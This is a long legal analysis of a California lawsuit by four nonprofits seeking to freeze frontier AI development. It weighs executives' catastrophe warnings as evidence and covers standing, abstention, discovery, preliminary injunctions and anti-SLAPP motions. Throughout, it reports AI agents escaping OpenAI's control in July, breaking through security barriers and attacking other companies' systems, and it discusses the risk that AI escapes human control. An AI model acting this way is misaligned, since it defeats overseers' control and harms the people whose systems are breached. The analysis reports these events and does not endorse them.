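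In *Sargon Enterprises, Inc. v. University of Southern California*, California's leading case on speculative expert testimony, a small manufacturer of dental implants sued the university for breach of contract over a clinical study of its implant. Sargon's revenue in 1998 was about $1.8 million, roughly 0.5% of the world market. Its expert, Skorheim, estimated its lost profits at between $220 million and $1.2 billion, depending on how innovative the jury thought the implant was compared with those of the industry's leaders. An industry veteran testified that the implant was "absolutely revolutionary". The trial judge excluded Skorheim's testimony as speculation, and the California Supreme Court (2012) agreed.

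The court told trial judges to exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on the wrong type of material, if that material does not support the expert's reasons, or if it is speculative. It repeated an older warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness". But it also warned judges against excluding too much. When deciding whether to admit an opinion, they should not settle scientific controversies, choose between competing experts, or demand certainty about the future.

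These limits apply to witnesses, but the 25% would be offered as Anthropic's own statement. According to the official comment on section 1220, also in Ford Motor Company's filing, a court can admit a party's own statement even if it would not have allowed it as testimony. That suggests the rules on opinion and personal knowledge do not keep such a statement out. The official comment on authorized admissions treats a representative's statement the same way. Section 1230, the exception for statements against interest, is stricter because it requires the speaker to have "sufficient knowledge of the subject". Anthropic therefore probably could not keep the 25% out just because Amodei cannot observe the future.

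The exemption does not make the figure any better supported. If the plaintiffs' expert adopted the 25% as his own estimate, *Sargon* would apply in full, and he would need a better basis for it than Amodei's statement. Even without an expert, the judge would have the same reasons to distrust a number that nobody has explained.

A judge can also exclude evidence that satisfies the hearsay rules. Training materials from the Contra Costa County bar association (CCCBA, 2024) include an official comment that a hearsay exception does not override other rules. The comment cites section 352, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of wasted time, undue prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof.

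Prejudice is mainly a worry with juries. Here the judge would decide the case alone, and would see Altman's line about the end of the world on the third page of the complaint anyway. Wasted time is a more realistic objection, because the parties could spend days on whether Altman was joking in 2015, or what Musk meant by a demon, and learn very little about the systems the companies are building now. A judge might reasonably exclude both remarks and keep Amodei's Senate testimony, which describes a specific danger and how Anthropic had studied it.

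Spoken remarks have a further weakness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 212. Statements of a Party Opponent* (2025) tells jurors to view testimony about a party's oral statements "with caution", because even honest witnesses often cannot repeat the exact words and may give a false impression by changing or omitting a few. The complaint, for example, omits "I think" and "sort of" from Altman's remark. A judge sitting alone would presumably be just as cautious, but a recording, a signed essay or a securities filing calls for much less caution.

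### What the 25% measures

Amodei's figure covers the future of AI as a whole. It comes with no time limit, no definition of "really, really badly" and no explanation of how he reached it.

The lack of a definition matters because different disasters call for different court orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 25% was made up of 10 points for governments using AI to rule permanently by surveillance, 10 for economic collapse and 5 for human extinction. A freeze on more capable systems would do little about surveillance, which existing models can already support, so those 10 points would lend little support to the plaintiffs' request.

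The lack of a method is a bigger problem. If a weather forecaster often predicts a 25% chance of rain, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. The future of AI will happen only once, so Amodei's 25% measures how confident he is, and nobody can compare it with a record of similar predictions. His 2023 range of 10% to 25% shows only that he is fairly consistent. In one respect his estimate is weaker than Skorheim's, because Skorheim showed his calculations, which allowed the judge to find the mistakes in them.

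It is also unclear what Amodei assumed everyone else would do. His estimate presumably allows for the safeguards and laws he expected, and perhaps for court orders. If so, the risk from unrestrained development could be higher than 25%, and the plaintiffs cannot treat his figure as the risk if the court does nothing.

The figure still has some value, because Amodei sees models and test results before the public does and, as the head of a company that sells AI, has an obvious reason to give a lower number. If an airline's chief executive put the chance of a crash at 25%, sensible passengers would get off without asking about his method, since they can travel another way. But a judge has to justify an order that binds five groups of companies, and an appeal court would look for the evidence behind it.

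### The difference an order would make

Even if 25% were exactly right, the judge would still need to compare the risk under an injunction with the risk without one to know what the injunction would achieve.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe over the next twenty years is 25% if the court does nothing. If the five groups stop building more capable systems, the risk falls only to 22%, because developers outside the case continue. The order then removes 3 percentage points, or about an eighth of the risk.

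Even a reduction of 3 points can justify such a drastic order because the harm is extreme. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, the reduction saves 24 million lives on average (0.03 × 800 million). The judge would have to compare that with what the public loses under the order. If more capable AI would have produced treatments that saved a million lives a year, and the order delayed them by five years, 5 million lives would be lost, still far fewer than the order would save on average.

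But this result depends heavily on the 3-point reduction in risk. The order breaks even at a reduction of about 0.6 of a point (5 million divided by 800 million). If outside developers replaced most of the halted work and the reduction were only 0.3 points, the order would save 2.4 million lives and lose 5 million. It could even increase the risk if the companies that stopped were more careful than the ones that overtook them. The judge cannot tell from the ten quoted warnings which of these cases is true.

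To establish a figure like 3 points, the plaintiffs would need evidence on at least these matters:

- which harm they mean, and over what period;
- how much of the risk comes from the defendants' future systems, as opposed to systems that already exist;
- what developers outside the case would do, including whether the defendants' researchers and investors would move to them;
- what would happen during the halt, since a delay lowers the long-term risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer or to regulate it.

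*Sargon* shows why the plaintiffs cannot ignore developers outside the lawsuit. The trial judge criticized Skorheim for never considering how competitors would respond to losing their customers, which left the court "forced to assume they would do nothing". An AI expert who assumed that the other developers would do nothing would make much the same mistake.

Subtracting one rough estimate from another is also unreliable. If the 25% and 22% estimates could each be off by ten points, independently, the 3-point difference means very little. The plaintiffs would do better to estimate the difference directly for one danger that experts understand fairly well. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, could testify about how much today's models help an untrained person, how much more the next models would probably help, and how soon outside developers could offer the same help. The specialist's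 claim would be much smaller than Amodei's, but the judge could test each part of it.

### Whether the executives mean it

Some critics think that AI companies warn of disaster because it benefits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, that is, to get rules that favor it over its competitors. Others regard the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful.

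Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, has made a similar criticism. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, responded in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* that the industry's "PR machine is now working overtime" and that it was hard to take the companies seriously. Common Dreams reported that the signers wanted governments to fund cyber defense and to give hospitals and water utilities access to "capable defensive AI". Some of the signers sell AI, and Branch objected that the plan would enrich the industry without protecting the public from it.

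The companies could try to use that response in court to show that even a plaintiff doubted the warnings. Public Citizen is now a party, so its own statements are admissible against it, and Branch was presumably authorized to speak for it on AI. This would probably backfire, because in the same statement Branch accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of deploying agents that broke through security barriers and attacked other companies. He was objecting that the industry had asked for government help while resisting binding rules, not claiming that the danger was imaginary.

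Amodei has angrily rejected the suggestion that he warns about AI in order to control the industry, but his denial is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence of sincerity is that some of the warnings are older than the companies. Altman and Musk both gave theirs before OpenAI existed, though Altman was not entirely disinterested, because he was already thinking about a laboratory. In May 2015, shortly before his remark about the end of the world, he emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". But in the same email he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. He was expressing the same worry in private as in public, which is hard to explain as marketing.

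Warnings are also more believable if acting on them puts the company at risk. Talk of slowing down has already exposed Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google to the separate antitrust lawsuit. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the AI users in Florida and California who sued object to a public agreement to "pace the frontier". A company that talked about danger only to attract customers would have little reason to take that risk. But competitors often profit from agreeing to compete less, so the agreement is not conclusive evidence of sincerity.

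The companies will find it awkward to call their own warnings insincere. If Anthropic told the court that the 25% was hype, it would discredit its chief executive while trying to sell shares to the public. It might also give the plaintiffs grounds for a fraud claim, which they have not yet made. The companies are more likely to argue that the executives were sincere but guessing. That is also their better argument, although they would be conceding much of what the plaintiffs need to prove about the executives' beliefs.

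### Whether independent experts agree

In paragraph 3 of the complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs claim that the warnings "are supported by science and independent experts in the field". This is true in the sense that many experts take the danger seriously, but scientists have not confirmed the odds the executives give.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is probably the best single source for the plaintiffs. It treats biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control as serious risks. But its contributors reported wide disagreement about how likely humans are to permanently lose control of AI, and judged that existing systems did not yet have the abilities this would require. The report appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents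 escaped, so the plaintiffs could argue that its assessment of current systems is out of date.

Surveys give a similar picture. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Most of the people invited did not respond, and expertise in building AI does not imply skill at forecasting. The results are also three years old, which is a long time in this field. Still, the companies would find it difficult to dismiss the danger as a fringe belief when the median respondent put the chance at 5% or more.

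The survey does not confirm Amodei's 25%, because the researchers were estimating a narrower and more extreme outcome. The plaintiffs also cannot count every similar opinion as separate support, because agreement between two people adds less than it seems to if both have drawn on the same book. Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, two months before he compared AI to a demon, and Altman praised it in a blog post in February 2015.

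An independent expert witness could give the plaintiffs most of what a quotation lacks: a definition of the harm, an explanation of how it would come about, and answers to questions about the data. The testimony would also count against all five groups, whereas Amodei's estimate counts only against Anthropic. The quotation would then have a smaller role. If Anthropic's lawyers called an expert's estimate of 10% alarmist, the plaintiffs could point out that the company's own chief executive had given a higher figure, though for a vaguer outcome.

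The companies would call their own experts, some of whom would put the risk of extinction close to zero. The judge could not exclude the plaintiffs' experts merely for being less persuasive. But with no jury, the judge would have to decide at the end of the trial which experts to believe, on a question that has divided the field for years.

### What an incident adds

An actual incident is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it supports a narrower claim. To cause human extinction, AI systems that escaped and broke into computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would also have to keep operating after people tried to stop them, gain the means to kill on an enormous scale, and use those means. The July escape is some evidence about the early steps but almost none about the last ones.

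July's escape should still change a judge's estimate somewhat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge had thought there was a 10% chance that developers would be unable to control much more capable systems. If such an escape was twice as likely in that case as otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If it was equally likely either way, because early safeguards often fail and engineers then fix them, the estimate should not change. Experts on the two sides would disagree about these relative likelihoods.

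Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems more convincing than the case for an injunction, and sees the lawsuit as an argument for independent safety audits and stricter controls on autonomous agents. The July escape supports those measures without any forecast of catastrophe. A judge who found the escape proven and the predictions of extinction too speculative might refuse to freeze frontier AI but consider ordering OpenAI to let outsiders inspect its test environments.

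## When the warnings would be tested, from the complaint to an injunction

When Australasian Lawyer published *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) on November 18, nobody had reported a ruling, a hearing or a motion in the case, a written response from a defendant, or an attempt to move the case to federal court. The copy of the complaint on the website of the plaintiffs' lead lawyer leaves the case number blank.

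The lack of activity is normal. A defendant in California has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so even a company that received it on the day of filing would have until December 14. Lawyers in large cases often agree to extend that deadline.

The companies also have 30 days to try to move the case to federal court, but they would probably struggle. The plaintiffs are suing only under the UCL, a state law, and a company sued in its home state generally can't move the case out of state court just because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California.

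### The demurrer

The companies will probably begin with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a complaint because the facts alleged, even if true, break no law. The judge hears no evidence at this stage and assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, including that Amodei gave his 25% estimate.

The judge assumes that factual allegations are true but can ignore legal conclusions, such as "Defendants must be stopped." The judge will therefore assume that Altman made his 2015 remark, which does not require assuming that he was right. But the plaintiffs also allege the danger in their own words, writing that the companies' systems pose catastrophic risks and that no reliable method exists to control them. The judge will probably have to accept much of this at this stage.

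California's rule on demurrers is unusually helpful to plaintiffs who make alarming claims. In *Del E. Webb Corp. v. Structural Materials Co.* (1981), the Court of Appeal told judges to accept the facts alleged "however improbable they may be", whereas a federal judge may dismiss a claim that is not plausible. A prediction of human extinction may therefore help plaintiffs more on a demurrer than at any later stage.

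The quotations are still useful here, because a plaintiff suing under the UCL must describe the facts with reasonable particularity. Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about biological weapons is more specific than a general allegation that Anthropic knew of the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs have less to offer against Google, Meta and SpaceX. They connect none of the three to a named incident in the opening of the complaint, so these companies could argue that the plaintiffs have alleged very little about their conduct beyond their public statements.

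If the judge agreed, the plaintiffs would usually get a chance to amend the complaint. They could replace their weaker quotations with stronger ones, such as Zuckerberg's explanation of why Meta must devote computing power to self-improvement.

A demurrer tests whether the quotations and the rest of the complaint together amount to a legal claim. For nuisance, the judge would ask whether the plaintiffs have alleged an unreasonable interference with a public right. If they have not, quoting more warnings would not fix the claim.

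### Judicial notice of the S-1

When ruling on a demurrer, a judge may also consider facts outside the complaint through judicial notice. This lets a court accept, without evidence, facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as the date of an election or the existence of a public record.

Anthropic's S-1 is a natural candidate for evidence. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reported in October that the company had warned investors that its products could pose "existential risk to humanity". That phrase is much closer to what the plaintiffs want to show than the sentence about insurance in their opening. The insurance sentence comes from an amended S-1 filed in November.

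A judge could take notice that Anthropic filed the document and that it contains those words, but not that AI is an existential risk. In *StorMedia Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that a document's truth and interpretation remain open to dispute after a court takes notice of it.

Judicial notice may help the companies more than the plaintiffs at first, because the judge already assumes the plaintiffs' quotations are real, while the companies could use it to supply missing context. In *Ingram v. Flippo* (1999), the Court of Appeal considered the full text of a letter and a press release that the plaintiff had quoted selectively. OpenAI could cite that decision in asking the judge to read the whole *New Yorker* passage about Altman's survival supplies. This would weaken one quotation but would not come close to ending the case.

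### Standing

Some early objections don't depend on whether the warnings are true. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* is about whether anyone can sue over an existential risk before disaster strikes, and the lawyers consulted for it urged caution. In this case, the first difficulty is section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice.

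The four nonprofits base their standing on resources they say they diverted from other work, although EconoTimes mentions only Irreplaceable Education Fund doing so. The discrepancy might not matter much, because one plaintiff with standing may be enough to keep the case going.

Their best authority is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that discouraged in-network doctors from referring patients to out-of-network providers. Its staff investigated the policy, advised doctors about it and took the matter up with Aetna and state regulators. The association estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours that the staff would otherwise have spent on other work. Two lower courts ruled that the association had no standing, but the California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that paid staff time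 can count as lost money or property.

The court set limits on this kind of standing:

- The organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission.
- It must have spent the resources in response to the practice.
- The spending must be separate from the cost of suing or preparing to sue.

Public Citizen, founded in 1971, should easily satisfy the requirement of an earlier mission. The Alliance for Secure AI has a mission that fits the case even better, but if its staff already worked full time on the dangers of AI, it would have to explain what the defendants made them stop doing. All four would also have to separate their AI research from their preparation of the 63-page complaint.

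The larger uncertainty is about the harm the nonprofits were responding to. Aetna's policy was already in force and affecting doctors. Money spent helping the victims of a cyberattack would be comparable, but counting money spent preparing for a superintelligence would extend the decision much further. The executives' warnings give the nonprofits a sensible reason for spending the money, since the companies themselves announced the danger. But if that were enough, any organization could gain standing by assigning someone to study a danger that an executive had described in an interview.

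A reasonably detailed allegation of diverted resources will probably be enough to survive a demurrer. The companies can challenge standing again at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence leaves any dispute for trial. The nonprofits would then need time sheets, budgets and testimony about abandoned projects. They would also need evidence connecting the spending to each company, which is harder than alleging the connection. Swenson reports that they blame harms threatened by "each of the companies' advancing AI models".

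Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and opposing a policy. If the companies got the case into federal court, they might win on standing, but the court would usually send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

### Leaving the question to legislators

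Even if the plaintiffs have standing, the judge could decline to decide the case. Under the doctrine of equitable abstention, California courts may refuse to issue an injunction under the UCL if doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy or take over a government agency's work. They may also refuse if an order would be too burdensome to supervise and a better remedy exists elsewhere.

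*Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare FHP, Inc.* (2001) shows how this can end a case early. PacifiCare, a health insurer, paid an intermediary a fixed monthly sum for each patient, and the intermediary went bankrupt owing money to a hospital. The hospital's owner claimed that PacifiCare had acted unfairly by putting so much financial risk on a weak company. To rule on that claim, a court would have had to decide how much risk was too much across the health care finance system. The Court of Appeal left the question to legislators and regulators and upheld the dismissal.

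The comparison is awkward for the nonprofits because a trial judge would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable in return for better medicines or faster research, and has no special ability to do so. The judge would also have to supervise five companies and decide whether each new model was "more capable" than an older one.

The executives' warnings may even help the companies here. When Altman, Amodei and Musk described the danger, they often asked for regulation. A defense lawyer could agree that the danger was serious and argue that Congress should therefore decide what to do about it.

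The plaintiffs can reply that there is no regulator to defer to. Courts usually abstain when an agency already supervises the business, as state agencies supervise health insurers, but Australasian Lawyer describes AI companies as largely overseeing their own safety practices. The plaintiffs can also cite *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc.* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal refused to abstain from a dispute over autism treatments because the judge only had to interpret a statute. That reasoning fits the hacking claims well, since a statute already makes unauthorized access to computers a crime, but it fits the freeze poorly because no statute limits how capable an AI system may be.

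Abstention is discretionary, and a judge might use it selectively, declining to freeze frontier AI while allowing the claims about escaped agents to continue.

### Discovery

If the case survives these objections, the warnings would also help the plaintiffs obtain better evidence. In discovery, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. California allows requests for anything relevant to the subject of the case if it is admissible or reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. A press quotation can therefore justify a request even if no judge would accept it as proof.

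The plaintiffs may send requests for documents ten days after serving the complaint. A demurrer doesn't automatically stop discovery, but an anti-SLAPP motion, which is an early request to strike claims based on protected speech, normally would.

| Public warning | What the plaintiffs could request |
|---|---|
| Amodei's 25% estimate | Internal estimates of catastrophic risk, with the definitions and dates behind them |
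| Anthropic's disclosure about insurance | Correspondence with insurers about how large a loss they would cover |
| Google DeepMind's paper on AGI | Records of who reviewed it, and later assessments of its safeguards |
| Zuckerberg's essay | Meta's plans for spending computing power on self-improvement |
| Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" | Safety assessments of SpaceX's most capable models |

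Internal estimates could fix the main defects of the 25% estimate. A memo might define the disaster, tie it to a particular model and give a period of years. But the internal documents could also be less alarming than the interviews. If Anthropic's researchers had estimated that its next model added almost nothing to the risk, the company would want the judge to see that estimate.

The companies would resist many of these requests. A judge can limit discovery if the burden outweighs the likely benefit, and lawyers' advice about the S-1 would be privileged. Details of how a model works are trade secrets, and some test results could help someone make a weapon. Judges often handle such material with a protective order that lets only lawyers and approved experts see it.

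The companies may already be collecting some of the evidence. Bot Mutiny, citing an Axios report, says that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The plaintiffs could ask for copies of whatever the companies handed over, and the companies would have trouble arguing that those documents were too much work to find.

The plaintiffs would also want to depose the executives. In *Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Superior Court* (1992), a claimant tried to depose the president of a large insurer, who had received copies of letters about the claim but had no real part in handling it. The Court of Appeal worried that lawyers would use such depositions to harass companies into settling. It held that a plaintiff must first show good cause to believe that a top officer has "unique or superior personal knowledge" of something relevant.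 Otherwise, the plaintiff must start with written questions and lower-ranking employees.

The public warnings make this test easier to pass than usual. Only Amodei can explain how he arrived at 25%, and no subordinate can testify to whether Altman was joking. A judge might reasonably let the plaintiffs briefly depose each man about his own statements but refuse questions about technical details that an engineer could answer better. Deposing a senior Google executive would be harder, because the plaintiffs quote none in their opening. Musk lives in Texas, so he probably would not have to travel to California, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could go to him.

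### The preliminary injunction

A trial could be years away. If the companies keep building more capable systems before then, an order that caps them at their November 2026 level would become much harder to carry out. The plaintiffs might therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant until the case is decided. Nobody had reported such a request by November 18. A long delay in asking would make it harder to persuade a judge that the danger was urgent.

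California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and they compare the harm the plaintiff would probably suffer without the order with the harm the defendant would suffer under it. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), which arose when a school district ran out of money and planned to close six weeks early, the California Supreme Court said that a stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. But the plaintiff must have some possibility of winning, no matter how serious the harm.

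The sliding scale seems made for a warning about extinction, since no harm is greater. But the judge considers *interim* harm, meaning harm between the request and the end of the case, and none of the executives put a date on the end of the world. Suppose that Amodei's 25% covered the next twenty years and that the risk was the same every year. The chance of disaster during a two-year wait for trial would be a little under 3%, and only part of that would come from the defendants' new systems. (Both the period and the even spread are invented.)

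The plaintiffs have a better argument than that number suggests. A company might build a system in 2027 that caused a disaster in 2035, and a judge who waited for trial would have missed the chance to stop the company from building it. A dangerous model would also be almost impossible to recall once its details had leaked. This argument depends on expert evidence about what the next systems will be able to do, and the quoted warnings contain very little.

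On the other side, the companies would describe lost revenue, departing researchers, competitors overtaking them, and users who would have benefited from better models. OpenAI might find this harder to argue than the others, because it has already stopped once. Reuters reports that after Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's new models, a spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable ones until it had more safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. Eleven days is much shorter than the several years a lawsuit can last, but the pause shows that a company can stop training without collapsing.

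The nonprofits would have to prove harm themselves, but judges may presume it when the plaintiff is a government. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought to stop a company from disposing of waste in breach of its permit. The California Supreme Court held that when a government is likely to prove a violation of a law that expressly provides for an injunction, judges should presume that the violation harms the public, because legislators have already made that judgment.

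The plaintiffs might also have to put up money. California requires a party that obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order proves wrong. Judges have discretion over the amount, but the four nonprofits could not come close to covering the losses from halting the main research of a company as large as Anthropic, let alone five such companies. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $64.35 billion by selling shares.

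### Harm that has not happened yet

Section 17203 of the UCL lets judges act early, because a court can forbid unfair competition by anyone who engages in it or "proposes to engage" in it. A judge still needs evidence about the future, and in this case has to predict two separate things.

The plaintiffs must show that the companies will probably do what the order would forbid. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a court cannot issue an injunction based only on one side's fears, and required evidence of a "realistic prospect" that the other side intended to do the prohibited act. The plaintiffs can easily meet this requirement because the AI companies announce their plans. For the order against recursive self-improvement, Zuckerberg's statement that Meta should spend enough on it to remain competitive is stronger evidence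 of intent than any remark about demons.

They must also show that the conduct will probably cause harm. For a future nuisance, the Court of Appeal in *Helix* expected an injury to be probable or imminent, and Amodei's 25% falls short of "probable" on its face. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge to accept a lower probability because the harm is so much greater. Some older decisions tend to support that approach, but none involved a risk that experts disagree about so widely.

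Further cyberattacks are easier to predict. The companies would say that they have fixed the weaknesses the escaped agents exploited, and could cite *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999), in which the Court of Appeal overturned an order against a man who had been violent once at a hospital, because nothing suggested he would be violent again. The plaintiffs would answer that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic continued for months. The risk of further attacks is the strongest basis for an early order, but it supports restrictions on how companies test and supervise their agents better than it supports a freeze.

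Judges usually decide these requests on written declarations, which witnesses sign under penalty of perjury. The companies can object to hearsay in them, so a stack of press clippings would not be enough. The plaintiffs would need declarations from people such as these:

- an engineer at Hugging Face who examined the July break-in;
- an official from one of the agencies whose systems the agents entered;
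- a security researcher who can explain why the companies' fixes are unlikely to work;
- a biologist who has tested how much current models help an untrained person make a weapon.

An executive's warning could accompany these declarations to show that the company had expected the same danger.

If the judge granted an order, the companies could appeal immediately. Whether they had to obey it in the meantime would depend on how the courts classified it. An appeal automatically suspends an order that compels a party to act, but an order that only forbids something normally stays in force. Both of the plaintiffs' proposed orders are worded as prohibitions. The companies would probably argue that the orders would still compel them to act, because they would have to stop a training run already under way and reassign the people and computers involved.

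## Free speech and the incentive to stop warning

An executive who warns the Senate about biological weapons may feel that a court is punishing him for speaking if a lawsuit against his company later quotes the warning. California gives defendants who object to being sued over their speech a special motion against a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", or SLAPP, a suit meant mainly to silence or exhaust a critic. In the classic case, a property developer sues a neighbor for opposing a project at a public hearing.

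Under *Section 425.16* (2024) of the California Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file an anti-SLAPP motion. A company that received this complaint the day it was filed would have until January 11, 2027. The motion can help even a defendant who expects to lose it, because it pauses discovery and either side can usually appeal the ruling immediately. If the companies won the motion, the four nonprofits would have to pay the companies' lawyers' fees.

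The judge decides the motion in two steps. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning. If the defendant shows this, the plaintiffs must show that the claim has at least "minimal merit". That standard is low, but the plaintiffs would need evidence to meet it, normally before discovery. They would not need evidence to survive a demurrer.

Most of the quoted warnings are clearly protected speech. The statute covers statements made before a legislative body, such as Amodei's Senate testimony, and public statements on an issue of public interest, including most of the other warnings. It is harder for the companies to show that the lawsuit *arises from* the warnings.

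### Speech as the wrong and speech as evidence

Sungho Park, an assistant professor of Korean origin at California State University, Los Angeles, sued for discrimination after the university denied him tenure. His allegations included prejudiced comments by a dean. The university filed an anti-SLAPP motion, arguing that its decision rested on evaluations and other protected communications. The Supreme Court of California unanimously ruled against the university in *Park v. Board of Trustees of the California State University* (2017). The court held that a claim may be struck only if the speech "itself is the wrong complained of", not if it is just evidence of the wrong or a step toward it.

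A judge tells the difference by looking at what the plaintiff has to prove and which of the defendant's acts would prove it. Park had to prove that the university denied him tenure for a discriminatory reason. The dean's comments might help show the reason, but Park could have left them out of his complaint and still made the same claim.

The nonprofits, too, could delete paragraphs 7 to 11, which contain all ten warnings. They would still be accusing the companies of developing and deploying dangerous systems and asking for the same two orders. Neither order would stop anyone, including Altman, from talking about AI or predicting catastrophe.

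The companies could argue that the warnings do more than this, because the plaintiffs must prove knowledge to establish a public nuisance. According to DWT's *The Annual Roundup of California Anti-SLAPP Appellate Decisions* (2020), a law firm's survey, the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Wilson v. Cable News Network* that protected conduct must supply at least one element of the claim. But the element in a nuisance case is the company's knowledge, which the plaintiffs could also prove with a memo or a test result. Park's claim had the same structure, since discriminatory motive was one of its elements.

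The Supreme Court of California also approved an older decision even closer to this lawsuit. In *Jespersen v. Zubiate-Beauchamp* (2003), two clients sued their former lawyers for malpractice. The lawyers had admitted misconduct in a sworn declaration and argued that the suit arose from the declaration. The lawyers lost because the clients were suing over the misconduct, and the declaration was only evidence of it.

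The companies might try to strike only the paragraphs that quote the warnings, but that would probably fail as well. In *Baral v. Schnitt* (2016), the same court allowed judges to strike part of a claim but did not let them remove allegations that merely provide context.

An AI company could make the more ambitious argument that building a model is itself expression. The statute also protects conduct that furthers speech on a public issue, and in a case discussed in *Park*, a television station successfully argued that choosing a weather presenter was such conduct. The company could similarly argue that training a model determines what it will tell the public. That would be a serious objection to an order governing what chatbots may say about politics. It is a much weaker defense of agents that break into another company's servers. But the freeze would also cover models that mostly produce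 text, so a judge could not dismiss the argument entirely.

The plaintiffs' decision not to allege fraud helps them here. If they accused a company of deceiving the public about safety, they would be suing over its statements. In a case reproduced by animallaw.info, for example, a plaintiff sued Tyson over its advertising and demanded that it put health warnings on its chicken. Tyson responded with an anti-SLAPP motion because the plaintiff was attacking what Tyson had said about its products.

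The US Constitution gives the companies little more protection than the state statute does. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not prevent a court from using a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. The defendant argued that people would censor themselves if their opinions could later be used against them at trial. The court thought this too speculative, since few people choose their words with a future prosecution in mind. But large companies employ lawyers to consider how their statements might be used in court, so the argument deserves more attention as policy than it gets as constitutional law.

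### The exemptions

A judge might never reach the distinction in *Park*, because courts consider the statute's exemptions first. The California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 425.17* (2023) exempts a lawsuit brought "solely in the public interest" if it meets three conditions:

1. The plaintiff does not seek anything greater than or different from what the public would get.
2. The suit would enforce an important right and bring a significant benefit to the public or a large group.
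3. Private enforcement is necessary, and costs the plaintiff more than the plaintiff's own stake in the case would justify.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these conditions generously in *Batis v. Dun & Bradstreet Holdings, Inc.* (2024). Odette Batis, a librarian, sued because a business database used her name and contact details to advertise subscriptions. The court judged the importance of her claim from her complaint alone. It also noted that she might recover only $750, less than the lawsuit would cost.

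The nonprofits should meet the first two conditions. They want two injunctions that would affect everyone equally, and a request for lawyers' fees does not count against them. The exemption applies only if the entire action is in the public interest. The plaintiffs in *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club* (2008) lost it because part of their suit sought seats on the Sierra Club's board, which would have benefited only them. The companies could point out that the nonprofits base their standing on their own lost resources, but the nonprofits are not asking for that money back.

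On the third condition, OpenAI has an argument that the other companies lack. Courts readily accept that a private suit is necessary when no public body has brought a similar one, but Florida and a group of eight other states have already sued OpenAI. The nonprofits could answer that those states have asked for less. No comparable public case against Google, Meta or SpaceX appears in the complaint's opening, so the judge could find private enforcement necessary against them but hesitate to find it necessary against OpenAI.

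If the judge applied this exemption, the companies would lose the motion and could not immediately appeal the ruling. They would therefore lose much of the delay that makes an anti-SLAPP motion attractive.

Another exemption, for commercial speech, fits this case badly. It applies to claims arising from factual statements that a seller aims at customers, about its own or a competitor's business, to promote sales. Burke and Wilcox (2010), in *California Supreme Court Narrowly Construes "Commercial Speech" Exemption to Anti-SLAPP Statute*, explain that the court read it narrowly in a case about a newspaper notice by a lawyer, Pierce Gore. The notice told owners of wooden decks that they might have legal rights if the builder had used certain galvanized screws. A screw manufacturer sued Gore for defamation and could not use the exemption.

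The nonprofits would have to argue that the companies' warnings were advertisements. Some critics believe this, but a plaintiff can hardly argue it while also asking a judge to treat the warnings as honest expressions of fear.

### Amodei's Senate testimony

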